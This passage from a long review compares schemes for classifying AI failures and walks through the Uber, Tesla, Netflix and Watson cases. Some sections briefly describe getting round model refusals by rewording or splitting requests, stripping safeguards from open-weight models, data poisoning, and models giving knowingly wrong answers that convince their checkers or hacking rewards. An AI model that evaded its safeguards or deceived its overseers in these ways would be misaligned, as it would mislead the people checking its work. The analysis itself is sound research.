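- **Transparency:** how to understand what a complicated system is doing.
- **Policy:** how to predict and respond to the economic and social consequences.

A footnote distinguishes attacking a legitimate system, which is a security problem, from using a system to attack someone else, which is abuse. For example, a criminal who fools a face recognition system poses a security problem, while one who trains a "smart hacker" program to break into a website is committing abuse.

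Older lists of computer failures did include misuse. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) reproduces Peter Neumann's 1994 list of computer-related risks, which includes "wilful system misuse" alongside design flaws, program bugs and faulty wiring.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists six related topics beyond its own problems: privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. Later schemes cover some of them. "AI Safety Gridworlds" treats attackers as a robustness problem, and the assurance category in DeepMind's framework of specification, robustness and assurance covers much of transparency. Abuse is harder to place in these schemes.

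### A system that does what its user wants

A criminal might ask a language model for an email that seems to come from a bank, then use it to steal passwords. A model that had learned its objective perfectly would write a more convincing email, so under the 2016 scheme the objective seems to be at fault. But the bank's security team might ask for the same email to train its staff. If the two requests are identical, no objective based only on requests and answers can allow one and forbid the other, because the harm depends on what the person does with the email.

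In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat harmful use as a separate starting point for catastrophe because it may begin with a system working as intended. They add that people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy.

Abuse is arguably a specification problem when the harmful purpose is clear from the request. A good model would refuse such a request, so an objective that rewards the model for complying is wrong. This argument doesn't cover the criminal in the footnote, who designed the hacking program and got exactly the objective they wanted.

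### Failures with and without an attacker

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists deliberate attacks and design failures together. The researchers, who worked at Microsoft and Harvard, wanted programmers, security staff, lawyers and policymakers to use the same terms. Microsoft then gave its engineers a guide to the threats to check for before deploying a machine learning system.

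The list has eleven intentional failures, in which an attacker makes a system give wrong answers, reveal private training data or give away the model itself. In one example, researchers added malicious records to the training data of a system that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. At a poisoning rate of 8 per cent, the dose changed by about 75 per cent for half the patients. In another, researchers copied a credit-rating model within ten minutes by sending it 1,150 queries. In seven of the eleven attacks, the attacker sends data or queries as an ordinary user would, with no conventional break-in. This matters legally because laws against hacking often depend on unauthorised access.

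The six unintentional failures include reward hacking, side effects and distributional shift, all described in 2016. Siva Kumar and colleagues define an unintentional failure as a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". This definition fits reward hacking but not another failure on their list, misreading a foggy image, because the answer isn't correct in any sense. Later policy guidance, *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), draws on their list and adds ambiguous requirements and coding errors.

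Sorting failures by intent can separate ones that have the same mechanism. A car that relies on seeing a stop sign will drive straight through the junction whether the wind has knocked the sign down or a vandal has taken it away, but only the first case is classed as unintentional.

Intent still matters to an engineer, because an attacker can make a rare fault common. Suppose a fault affects one image in a million and a system handles 10,000 images a day. In ordinary use, the fault appears about once every 100 days, but an attacker who knows which image triggers it can cause it on every attempt.

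The list barely covers abuse. The closest entry is "reprogramming", in which an attacker makes a system do a job it wasn't built for. For instance, an attacker might get a photo service's image software to solve the picture puzzles that websites use to block automated programs, and then create spam accounts. But a criminal may be able to get a fake bank email from a language model without making it do anything it wasn't built for.

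### The argument for structural causes

By 2019, dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse had become a prevailing approach, according to Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They argue that this division hides *structural causes*, features of the surroundings, such as competition, that make harm more likely without any single faulty system or ill-intentioned user. In steps, the argument runs:

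1. "Accident" and "misuse" describe the last step before the harm, which is a system behaving in an unintended way or a person using it badly.
2. People who think in these terms look for ways to change one agent, for example by stopping a criminal or making an engineer more careful.
3. In many situations, changing one agent would leave the risk about as high as before, because others face the same pressures.
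4. Technology can itself create such pressures, even when it works as designed and nobody misuses it.
5. Anyone who wants to reduce the risk should therefore study the pressures as well as the last step.

One example of a structural cause comes from early 2018, when an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had turned the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit.

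The crash shows how looking only at the last step can mislead, since better vision software would not have reconnected the brake. It is weaker evidence that changing one agent makes little difference, because an engineer who insisted on keeping the brake connected might have saved this pedestrian. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that other teams under the same pressure would take similar risks, which is plausible, but one crash is not enough to show it.

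The railways of 1914 are a possible example of how technology can create pressure. On one account of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced European governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a war. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe see a possible parallel in nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to find an enemy's missiles and submarines, a government that only wanted to defend itself might strike first in a crisis. This could happen without any AI system malfunctioning or taking part in the fighting. They say it is not yet clear how plausible this is.

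### Objections to the term

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that builds on their work, warns against treating structural risk as a third category beside accidents and misuse. Any accident or misuse can have structural causes, so it makes little sense to ask what share of the risk is structural. The post recommends asking how important structural causes are for a particular risk. In the comments, a co-author later questioned sorting risks this way at all, because harm often comes from a mixture of bad intent, incompetence and incentives.

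Others disagree about what the terms "accident" and "structural" imply about blame. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objects that "accident" makes a harm sound unpredictable even when developers knew of the danger and didn't take it seriously enough. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, replied that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, whereas "structural" suggests that nobody in particular was at fault. Krueger thought this was a good point, but worried that talk of accidents makes people think developers only need to be more careful.

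Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, defended the word "accident" but agreed that accidents and misuse don't cover everything. For example, two countries could each tell an advanced AI system to win a war, and everyone could die in the crossfire. Each system would have done what its own side asked, and neither side would have to be a "bad actor".

The comments on the *Clarifications* post also suggest borrowing finer grades from the law: intent, a known side effect, recklessness, negligence and accident. The Uber engineers' decision might well count as recklessness or negligence, neither of which fits the split between accident and misuse. But these grades measure blame, so they are more useful to a court than to an engineer, because the engineer should reconnect the brake whichever grade applies.

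A classification by mechanism can cover part of the structural argument. In the Uber crash, the disabled brake is the mechanism, and the pressure on the team is a failure cause in the IEC's sense. An accident record could list the two in separate columns. The nuclear example doesn't fit because no system has failed, so there is no mechanism to record.

### Mechanisms inside a wider frame

In April 2025, Google DeepMind published a broader division of risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe four areas:

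- **Misuse:** a user intentionally has the system cause harm, against the developer's intent. A hacker might use it to attack critical infrastructure.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. It might give answers that it knows are wrong but that convince the people checking them.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing that it will. An agent running a power grid might burn out a line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance.
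- **Structural risks:** harm arises from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025) groups risks that have similar remedies, and says that its areas overlap and don't cover everything. Google DeepMind's announcement of the paper, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), uses "accidents" for what the paper calls mistakes. This is confusing for anyone who knows *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which classes reward hacking as an accident, because the 2025 paper usually classes it as misalignment.

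"Knowingly" also has an unusually broad meaning here. A system counts as causing harm knowingly if the reason for the harm lies in the system or its training, for example in a faulty reward. A robot trained without a penalty for breaking things is misaligned when it breaks a vase, even if it has no concept of vases. By contrast, a system that jokes about death to a user at a funeral has made a mistake if nobody told it about the funeral.

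Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment because they are concerned with severe harms, those that could "significantly harm humanity". Mistakes involve no adversary, so they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, to work about as well on AI mistakes as it does on human ones. They say these practices have made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though partly because "severe" is such a high bar. Their argument is less reassuring about lesser harms, such as those caused by CrowdStrike's faulty update.

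The paper leaves out structural risks because each one often needs its own solution, and the solutions often require new norms or institutions that a developer can't easily provide. This is a reasonable way for a company to divide up its work, but it doesn't show that structural risks are smaller, and the paper calls them "a much bigger category".

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, groups AI risks into three categories. *Malicious use* includes scams and cyberattacks. *Malfunctions* include unreliable output and loss of control. *Systemic risks* come from the widespread use of AI across society, for example when people lose jobs or rely on AI so much that they think less critically. The report says that these categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

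The table applies each scheme's definitions to five cases.

| Case | 2016 scheme | Google DeepMind, 2025 | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot breaks a vase that its reward ignores | Side effect | Misalignment | Malfunction |
| A robot throws away boxes, unaware that its new customers reuse them | Distributional shift | Mistake | Malfunction |
| A criminal gets a company's chatbot to write scam emails | Set aside as abuse | Misuse | Malicious use |
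| A criminal trains a hacking program | Set aside as abuse | No clear place | Malicious use |
| Many companies adopt AI and hire fewer junior writers | Set aside as policy | Structural risk | Systemic risk |

The 2025 paper does not clearly classify the criminal's own hacking program, because its definition of misuse requires harm "against the intent of the developer", and here the criminal is the developer. The announcement defines misuse as deliberately using an AI system for harmful purposes, which covers this case.

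Structural and systemic risks also differ more than the last row suggests. The *Report*'s systemic risks are effects of widespread AI use. It treats the pressure to put speed before safety as a reason why risks are hard to manage, not as a risk itself. The *Report* would therefore put the pressure on Uber's engineers in a different chapter from the crash.

### A model talked into giving dangerous help

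Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests. The *Report* says that getting around these safeguards has become harder, but users can still sometimes succeed by rewording a request or breaking it into smaller steps. If a criminal does this and uses the answer to hurt someone, the case is misuse because the criminal intended harm. It is also a robustness failure because the developer wanted the model to refuse and the attack got it to comply.

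Misuse and robustness failures can occur separately. A novelist who rewords a refused request out of curiosity may get a dangerous answer and do nothing with it, which is a robustness failure without misuse. A criminal may also misuse a model that nobody trained to refuse, so there is no trained refusal to get around.

Misuse is even harder to classify when a user splits a request into steps. Suppose a user asks ten harmless questions and the model answers each correctly, but together the answers amount to dangerous instructions. If the developer's objective judged answers one at a time, the model did exactly what it was trained to do, and the fault is in the specification. Training the model to resist rewording would not help. The developer would need a check on the whole conversation.

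Published lists classify similar attacks differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts "adversarial AI" under misuse, whereas the gridworlds put adversaries under robustness. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) classes "malicious use" as an ethics risk and "adversarial attacks" as a safety risk, but defines the attacks as "external misuse". The 2016 footnote doesn't settle the classification, because the criminal attacks the model in order to use it against someone else, which makes the case both a security problem and abuse.

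Recording both the user's intent and how the safeguard failed makes sense because they call for different remedies. A developer can limit dangerous abilities to approved users or block an account that keeps triggering alarms. It can also retrain the model on the requests that got through. When a case falls into more than one area, Shah and colleagues recommend using remedies from each.

Some of these remedies are unavailable for *open-weight* models, whose learned parameters anyone can download. According to the *Report*, users can run these models where the developer can't monitor them and can remove the safeguards more easily. A criminal who removes the safeguards doesn't need to find prompts that get around them.

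### A firm that releases early

Suppose two companies each have a model that needs three more months of testing. The table shows each company's profit in millions, with company A's first.

| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| **A releases now** | 14, 4 | 7, 7 |

A and B each earn more by releasing now, whatever the other does. Both therefore release now and earn 7 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had waited. Now suppose A's model leaks customers' records when it processes a type of document that was missing from its tests.

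Classified by mechanism, the leak is a case of distributional shift, and A's engineers can fix it. But A still has an incentive to release early, and its next model may have another fault that three months of testing would have found. A more cautious chief executive might not help much either, because customers may move to B's untested model if A waits while B releases.

A regulator could change the incentive by fining companies 5 million for releasing before testing is complete. A company that releases early would then earn 9 million if its rival waits and 2 million if its rival also releases early. Waiting would earn 10 million and 4 million in the same two cases, so it would be the better choice in both. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that the main obstacle to such measures within a country is usually that regulators lack resources and expertise. Between countries, there is no overall authority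 to impose the fine.

Neither this leak nor the Uber crash would count as a structural risk under the definition in Shah and colleagues' paper, because better safety controls on A's system would have prevented the leak and leaving the brake on would have prevented the crash. Dafoe is an author of both papers, but "structural" has a different meaning in each. In the 2019 paper it describes a cause that can contribute to any accident, and in the 2025 paper it describes a harm that no single change could have prevented. The narrower meaning makes the four areas easier to distinguish, but someone who looks only under "structural risks" will miss accidents that competition made more likely.

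### Was the narrow scope a mistake?

The best defence of the 2016 scheme is that its limited scope made experiments possible. Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments for each of their five problems, and later researchers could build a grid world with a vase or an off switch. It is hard to see what the equivalent experiment would have been for a race between companies. Amodei and colleagues also called work on the six topics they set aside urgent and promising, so they weren't claiming that only accidents mattered.

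Separating accidents from misuse also corrected the common assumption that an AI catastrophe requires someone who wants it to happen. Byrnes reports that people new to the subject often assume this even after hearing many times that it's wrong. Krueger accepts that the distinction was probably a useful simplification in the 2016 paper, but doesn't think it is a good framework for understanding the risks.

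Krueger argues, as do Zwetsloot and Dafoe, that this simplification outlived its purpose and drew attention away from incentives. They base this on how people discuss AI risk. They don't count papers or funding, so they don't show how much attention shifted or whether the 2016 paper caused it. A wider frame was possible at the time, because Russell and colleagues had already included economics, law and ethics in their 2015 research priorities.

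The narrow scope seems justified for a research agenda, but not for a list of the ways AI can cause harm. Even for research, it works only if someone else studies the excluded topics. Zwetsloot and Dafoe complained in 2019 that social scientists had been slow to do so, with some exceptions, especially in economics. Six years later, Google DeepMind's paper again left structural risks to others.

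## Operators, organisations and affected people

The 2016 scheme is meant for accidents rather than misuse or competition. Raji and Dobbe argue that it explains even accidents badly. They match three of its five problems to four real cases: two fatal car crashes (safe exploration), a privacy lawsuit (side effects) and an abandoned medical project (scalable oversight).

### The Uber crash

The Uber crash that Zwetsloot and Dafoe used to illustrate structural causes happened on 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona. The victim was a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Raji and Dobbe treat the crash as an exploration failure, because Uber was testing unfinished software on public roads to collect data for improving it.

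According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It labelled her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and whenever the label changed, it ignored her earlier positions. Its software also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. It then delayed braking for a second, as Uber had designed it to do in case of a false alarm. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to step in, but was watching a television show on a phone.

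The car was following a fixed route that Uber's cars had driven about 50,000 times, so it wasn't exploring in the 2016 sense. The crash does belong in the third branch, since a car that predicted the woman's path correctly would have slowed down. But the fault was an overly simple model of how pedestrians move, which is neither unsafe exploration nor distributional shift.

It makes more sense to say that Uber was exploring. The usual advice is to explore only where someone can take over in time, and Uber had weakened several of the arrangements for that. It had switched off the emergency brake that Volvo built into the car. Zwetsloot and Dafoe blamed competitive pressure for this, but the NTSB's explanation is that Volvo's radar might have interfered with Uber's. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew from two operators to one. Supervisors could watch video of the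 operators but rarely did.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Uber crash was the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors, and traced those to the company's "inadequate safety culture". Raji and Dobbe are therefore not quite right to write that the NTSB declared this culture the official cause.

The correction barely weakens their argument, because the NTSB also found that people who supervise a machine that rarely fails typically become distracted for long periods. This operator had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. Uber could have expected operators' attention to lapse, but it wouldn't have learned this from a diagnosis of "unsafe exploration".

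### The Tesla crash

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla hit the side of a lorry turning across its path, killing the Tesla's driver. The car was using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Raji and Dobbe count this as exploration too, because Tesla trains new models on data from its customers' cars.

Nothing in the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) suggests that the car was experimenting or that any part of it broke. Tesla hadn't designed the system to detect crossing traffic. The owner's manual told drivers to use automatic steering only on highways with entry and exit ramps, but the car let them use it elsewhere, including on this road. If the crash fits any of the five problems, it is distributional shift.

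The NTSB's probable cause was the lorry driver's failure to give way combined with the Tesla driver's inattention, which it blamed on overreliance on automation. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. Tesla used force on the steering wheel as a proxy for attention, which the NTSB considered a poor one because a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. This proxy measured what a person was doing, while the 2016 scheme deals with bad proxies for what a machine should do.

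Raji and Dobbe describe a "bewildered and terrified driver" who was not prepared to act, but the NTSB found no sign that the driver knew a crash was coming. The remedies differ, because a terrified driver needs more time and an unaware one needs a warning.

Tesla later made Autopilot warn drivers sooner when they took their hands off the wheel, and made automatic steering unavailable for up to an hour after three rounds of alerts. But Autopilot still worked on any road with adequate lane markings. In 2019 another Tesla driver died when the car went under a lorry at Delray Beach, Florida. The NTSB gave nearly the same causes as before and added Tesla's failure to limit the system to the conditions it was designed for. The technical weakness was already well known by then, so describing its mechanism again doesn't explain why it was still there.

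### Netflix and Watson

The side-effects case is *Doe v. Netflix*, a class action over the Netflix Prize, a public contest to improve the company's film recommendations. Netflix released subscribers' records without their names for the contest, but researchers showed that they could still identify people from them. Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have been as willing to compromise if US law did not protect video records so strongly.

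This is an odd example of a side effect, because the harm came from releasing data to build an AI system, not from anything the system did. An impact penalty on the finished recommender would not have prevented it. Amodei and colleagues would have put the case under privacy, one of the topics they set aside.

Raji and Dobbe want "side effect" to include the harms of producing AI systems. Facial recognition, for example, needs millions of people's faces. Low-paid workers label disturbing images, and training large models uses a lot of energy. These harms are real, but they call for remedies such as consent, better pay and cleaner power, which differ from the remedies for a robot breaking a vase.

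The oversight case is a cancer adviser that the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston developed with IBM's Watson. The hospital spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law blocked access to patient records, so the system learned from official guidelines and journal articles. Its advice was often too general to help in practice, and the project closed before any doctor trusted it enough to use on patients.

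Raji and Dobbe also describe a cancer drug approved in 2018 on the basis of results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised the guidelines for lung cancer, but four cases were too few to change Watson's advice. This is a good example of a system that learns too slowly from rare evidence. But it can't explain why the Houston project closed, because Raji and Dobbe cite a 2017 source for the closure.

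Scalable oversight fits this case only in part. Guidelines were a proxy for experience with patients, which fits the category. But the obstacle was the law, not the cost of checking, so a bigger inspection budget wouldn't have helped.

### Systems that don't work

The Houston project harmed no patients, but it didn't do its job. In a 2022 paper, "The Fallacy of AI Functionality", Raji and others argued that many systems in use don't work either, and that people who debate the ethics of AI too often assume they do.

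Some of these systems fit the 2016 scheme badly. One example is software meant to predict from a photograph whether someone will commit a crime. If faces carry no such information, even a perfect learner with infinite data can't do this. Under the scheme, this would therefore count as a problem with the objective, but "predict correctly" was a reasonable objective, and no better one would help. No branch of the scheme includes the remedy, which is not to build the software.

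Raji and Dobbe similarly report that Watson's most successful product was for genomics, where the data are structured and consistently recorded. Choosing a suitable task mattered more than trying to make an unsuitable one work.

### Whose intentions count?

The cases support a general argument, which can be set out like this:

1. People who use these schemes define a failure as a departure from what the designer intended.
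2. That standard protects everyone only if the designer means well by everyone the system affects.
3. They also look for causes in things developers control, such as the reward, the training data and the test environment.
4. In practice, harm often comes from a conflict between the designer's interests and other people's, or from the way operators and managers handle the system.
5. The schemes therefore miss much of what makes deployed systems dangerous.

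The first two premises seem right. Suppose the warehouse company speeds up its robots by a fifth, and the people who unload them start getting back injuries. If managers foresaw and accepted this, the robots are working as intended and the 2016 scheme doesn't cover the injuries. The Uber crash raises the same difficulty. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that it "was not an accident" because it was predictable and avoidable. The word "unexpected" in Amodei and colleagues' first definition might therefore exclude one of the best-known deaths involving an AI system.

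One fix would be to keep the categories but change whose wishes count. The packers could help write what the 2018 scheme calls the ideal specification. If that specification included a safe working pace, the faster robots would count as an ordinary specification failure.

This works as long as people agree. If the company wants speed and the packers want a slower pace, the same robot fails by one specification and succeeds by the other. An engineer can record both verdicts but has no technical way to choose between them. Raji and Dobbe want affected communities to help set safety requirements and to have real ways of objecting. A classification of failure mechanisms can't replace that participation, because it doesn't settle who decides.

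The third premise is true of the 2016 scheme but less true of later ones. For example, the assurance category in a later scheme includes monitoring a system and being able to stop it. But it covers Tesla's poor checks on drivers only if we count the driver as part of the system.

### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, counts the driver as part of the system, along with the driver's managers and regulators. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on her work in *Unsafe at any AUC* to argue that AI developers are ignoring lessons from past disasters. (AUC is a common score for classifiers.) In this account, safety depends on controls that keep a system out of hazardous states. An accident can happen even when every part meets its specification, because of how the parts, including people, interact.

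Applied to the Tempe crash, with the NTSB's findings, the approach gives a picture like this:

| Who or what had control | Means of control | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The driving software | The brakes | It waited a second, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften a crash |
| The operator | The brakes and steering wheel | The operator was watching a television show |
| Supervisors | Video from a camera facing the operator | They rarely watched it |
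| Uber's managers | A second operator and Volvo's emergency brake | They removed one and switched off the other |
| The state of Arizona | Permission to test | It had no process for reviewing safety plans |

Fixing the failure in almost any row of the table might have saved the woman, and fixing those in the lower rows would also have protected people elsewhere. The table also shows where information stopped being passed on. Uber had a camera pointed at the operator, but the footage seldom reached anyone who could act on it.

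Controls like these can weaken without anyone deciding to abandon them. Williams and Yampolskiy describe "practical drift", in which daily practice slowly departs from written procedure. A good safety record encourages drift, because each uneventful month makes the precautions look less necessary. Uber, for instance, had written rules on drug tests but enforced them only sporadically.

Kroll and colleagues call the Uber operator a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame when a larger system fails. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. The term fits best when the person had little real control, but this operator could brake. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. But people are very poor at watching for rare machine failures, so punishing one operator does little to keep others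 alert.

### What an engineer can do with this

The technical diagnosis still holds. After the crash, Uber changed its software so that it keeps a record of an object's path when the object's label changes, and allows for people crossing the road anywhere. Fortune (2019) reported Uber's claim that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. If so, the software change alone would probably have saved the woman. Uber also brought back the second operator, created a separate safety department and fitted cameras that send an alert when an operator looks away for several seconds. An investigator who considered only safety culture might have left the faulty tracking in place.

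Defenders of the 2016 scheme can also say that it was never presented as covering the whole field. That is an adequate reply to the Netflix case but not to the two crashes, because a classification of accidents should explain unintended harm from automated systems.

A more practical complaint is that organisational accounts give engineers no guidance on what to build. Advice to "improve the safety culture" is about as useful as "be more careful", which Li and colleagues refused to count as a safeguard. Kroll and colleagues partly agree, warning that nobody can install a culture like an operating system and that appointing an official critic achieves little if coworkers treat the criticism as a formality.

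Some organisational remedies are quite specific. Kroll and colleagues give the example of the *error budget* that large internet companies use. Managers decide in advance how much failure a service may have, and hold back launches once the service has reached that limit. With a target of 99.9 per cent availability, a service may be down for about 43 minutes in 30 days. An AI company could set a similar limit on unauthorised changes by its agents. The budget works only if managers stick to it when a launch is due, but Kroll and colleagues note that leaders often keep the power to override it.

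### Safety and ethics in 2026

The dispute is partly about which risks deserve attention. Kroll and colleagues think most work on alignment, robustness and benchmarks improves components, which is necessary but doesn't make a whole system safe. They object that the focus on hypothetical future AI distracts from the systems people use now.

Their evidence comes mostly from disasters. They attribute Chernobyl partly to constant haste, and the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank partly to a culture that rejected bad news. The bank's risk staff ran a test that revealed its vulnerability to rising interest rates, and then changed the model's assumptions. These explanations are plausible, but plenty of organisations rush and dislike bad news without a disaster, so the cases can't show how much either habit adds to the risk. The cases also provide little evidence about whether a future AI model might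 work against its developers.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* examines the split between AI safety and AI ethics, using 1,780 safety papers and 1,770 ethics papers. Ethics researchers have mostly studied injustice and harms that have already happened, while safety researchers have mostly tried to anticipate risks from capabilities AI may develop. Both fields are concerned about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. The paper recommends that they work together on such problems while acknowledging their other disagreements.

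The split may be somewhat narrower than these papers suggest, because the safety collection leaves out work on particular applications, such as safe AI for electrical grids. One would expect that work to cover the operators and control rooms that Raji and Dobbe say the field neglects.

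## How well the categories sort research and recorded failures

Researchers have used categories like these to sort published AI safety papers and records of AI failures. Papers should be easier to sort because they usually name the problem they address, while a record of a failure may leave out the cause.

### Eight types of risk in 383 papers

The most useful test for papers is the 2025 review *AI Safety for Everyone*, by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh. On 1 November 2023, they searched two large databases for work that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed citations from 11 influential papers. They found 2,783 papers and kept 383 after reading the abstracts and then the full texts. They left out papers that gave no safety reason for the work or applied only to one narrow field.

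The eight types of risk in the table were developed from DeepMind's categories of specification, robustness and assurance. The last column gives the closest DeepMind category for each type.

| Type of risk | Papers | Share of labels | Closest DeepMind category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | 110 | 23.2% | Robustness |
| Lack of monitoring | 72 | 15.2% | Assurance |
| System misspecification | 66 | 13.9% | Specification |
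| Lack of control enforcement | 57 | 12.0% | Assurance |
| Unsafe exploration | 54 | 11.4% | Robustness |
| Adversarial attacks | 49 | 10.3% | Robustness |
| Distributions that change over time | 47 | 9.9% | Robustness |
| Undesirable behaviour | 20 | 4.2% | Specification |

Some papers address several risks and so have several labels, which is why the percentages are shares of the 475 labels. Noise and outliers make up 23.2 per cent of the labels but appear in 28.7 per cent of the papers.

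By this count, about 55 per cent of the labels concern robustness, 27 per cent assurance and 18 per cent specification. Leike and colleagues argued in 2017 that specification deserved priority, but researchers seem to have published about three times as much on robustness as on specification.

The choice of search terms probably explains some of that lead. "Robust" was one of only three safety terms, and the search had no terms for monitoring, interpretability or rewards. A paper on classifying data with mislabelled examples would turn up easily, since such papers often call their methods robust, but a paper on reward hacking would turn up only if it used one of the three terms.

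The labels also cover some unexpected work. The review's two most prominent examples under system misspecification are about making a model forget some of its training data and retraining models quickly, neither of which is about a wrong objective. Training language models on human feedback, which tries to get the objective right, comes under lack of control enforcement. Research on agents that bypass their reward signal appears under both control enforcement and undesirable behaviour, so these figures can't show how much research there is on reward hacking.

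Distributional shift is also split between categories. Most of it belongs under distributions that change over time, but a well-known method for detecting unfamiliar inputs belongs under noise and outliers.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their search predates most work on today's agents and that, by keeping mainly to peer-reviewed papers, they missed much of the research from AI companies, preprints and online forums. They also say that adding their own keywords to each paper may have introduced bias, though they think the number of papers makes the effect minimal. A large number of papers evens out random mistakes, but it doesn't correct a consistent bias in how they read the papers.

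The review is also a poor guide to which failures happen in practice. Only 7 of the 383 papers tested systems in the real world, compared with 86 that used simulated agents.

### Research agendas that sort by task

The Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities from a yearly meeting of more than 100 scientists, officials and company researchers. It groups research by purpose. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the 2025 edition, has three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems in use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds a fourth, societal resilience, which means preparing society for the failures and misuse that prevention doesn't stop. The contributors added it because incidents of both kinds had increased.

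Most of the older categories survive somewhere in the 2026 edition, but few of them are main headings.

| Older category | Place in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|
| Specification | A heading under development |
| Reward hacking | Under specification, and again under control |
| Robustness to attack | A heading under development, and again under testing |
| Distributional shift | No heading; testing covers unfamiliar conditions |
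| Safe exploration | No heading |
| Scalable oversight | Under control |
| Monitoring | Under control for single systems, and under societal resilience for AI use across society |

Reward hacking appears twice because developers have to write objectives that are harder to exploit, and testers have to cope with models that exploit loopholes in the tests. Safe exploration remains mainly in the form of sandboxing, which is listed as a way to limit what an agent can do.

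The boundaries between the areas also depend on what counts as the system. The 2025 edition gives the example of a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons, which falls in one area if it is part of the system and in another if it is something added to control the system. The distinction hardly matters to someone funding research on filters, but an engineer would have to settle it before classifying a failed filter.

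The 2026 edition also leaves out narrow systems such as self-driving cars, so the Uber and Tesla crashes would be outside its scope. Its contributors think existing methods could probably have prevented some recent incidents, and they want research into why companies didn't use them. The 2016 scheme has no category for questions like this about organisations.

### What agreement scores measure

*From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) calls for an AI version of aviation's confidential database of near misses, with shared categories for root causes. The database would be useful only if different people assigned the same categories to the same incident.

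Two coders will sometimes agree by luck, so studies often report a corrected score such as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

The statistic κ measures agreement between coders as (A − E) / (1 − E), where A is the share of cases on which they agree and E is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two coders sort 100 incidents into two equally common categories and agree on 80. They would agree on about 50 by chance, so κ is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure on which 1 and 0 mean the same things. By convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions, while one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones.

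### Coding news reports and transcripts

In 2022, Pittaras and McGregor designed a classification scheme for the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. The scheme records a system's goals, its methods and the technical failures behind an incident. News reports often leave out technical causes, so the people classifying an incident can mark a failure as "known" or only "potential". This is a sensible way to handle missing evidence, but they identify potential causes partly from general knowledge of similar systems, so a count of those causes partly reflects what they expect to go wrong.

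*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) has much better evidence. It identifies 14 failure modes from transcripts of language models working in teams, and groups them into faults in the system's design, breakdowns between agents, and poor checking of the result. The expert coders' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.88.

The agreement score is high, but the coders had refined the definitions over several rounds, so newcomers might agree less. Many of the 14 modes also describe behaviour visible in the transcript, such as an agent repeating a step or stopping too early, which a coder can recognise without knowing what in the model's training caused it.

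Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, published a list of failure modes for agents in 2025. The list separates security failures from safety failures, and failures new to agents from those already seen in other AI systems. The team drew on its own testing, had people across the company check the list, and refined it through interviews with practitioners outside Microsoft. The team didn't build the list by classifying a fixed set of records, so it doesn't show how often engineers would agree on a failure's category or how many incidents would fit none of the categories.

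### Three labels for each failure

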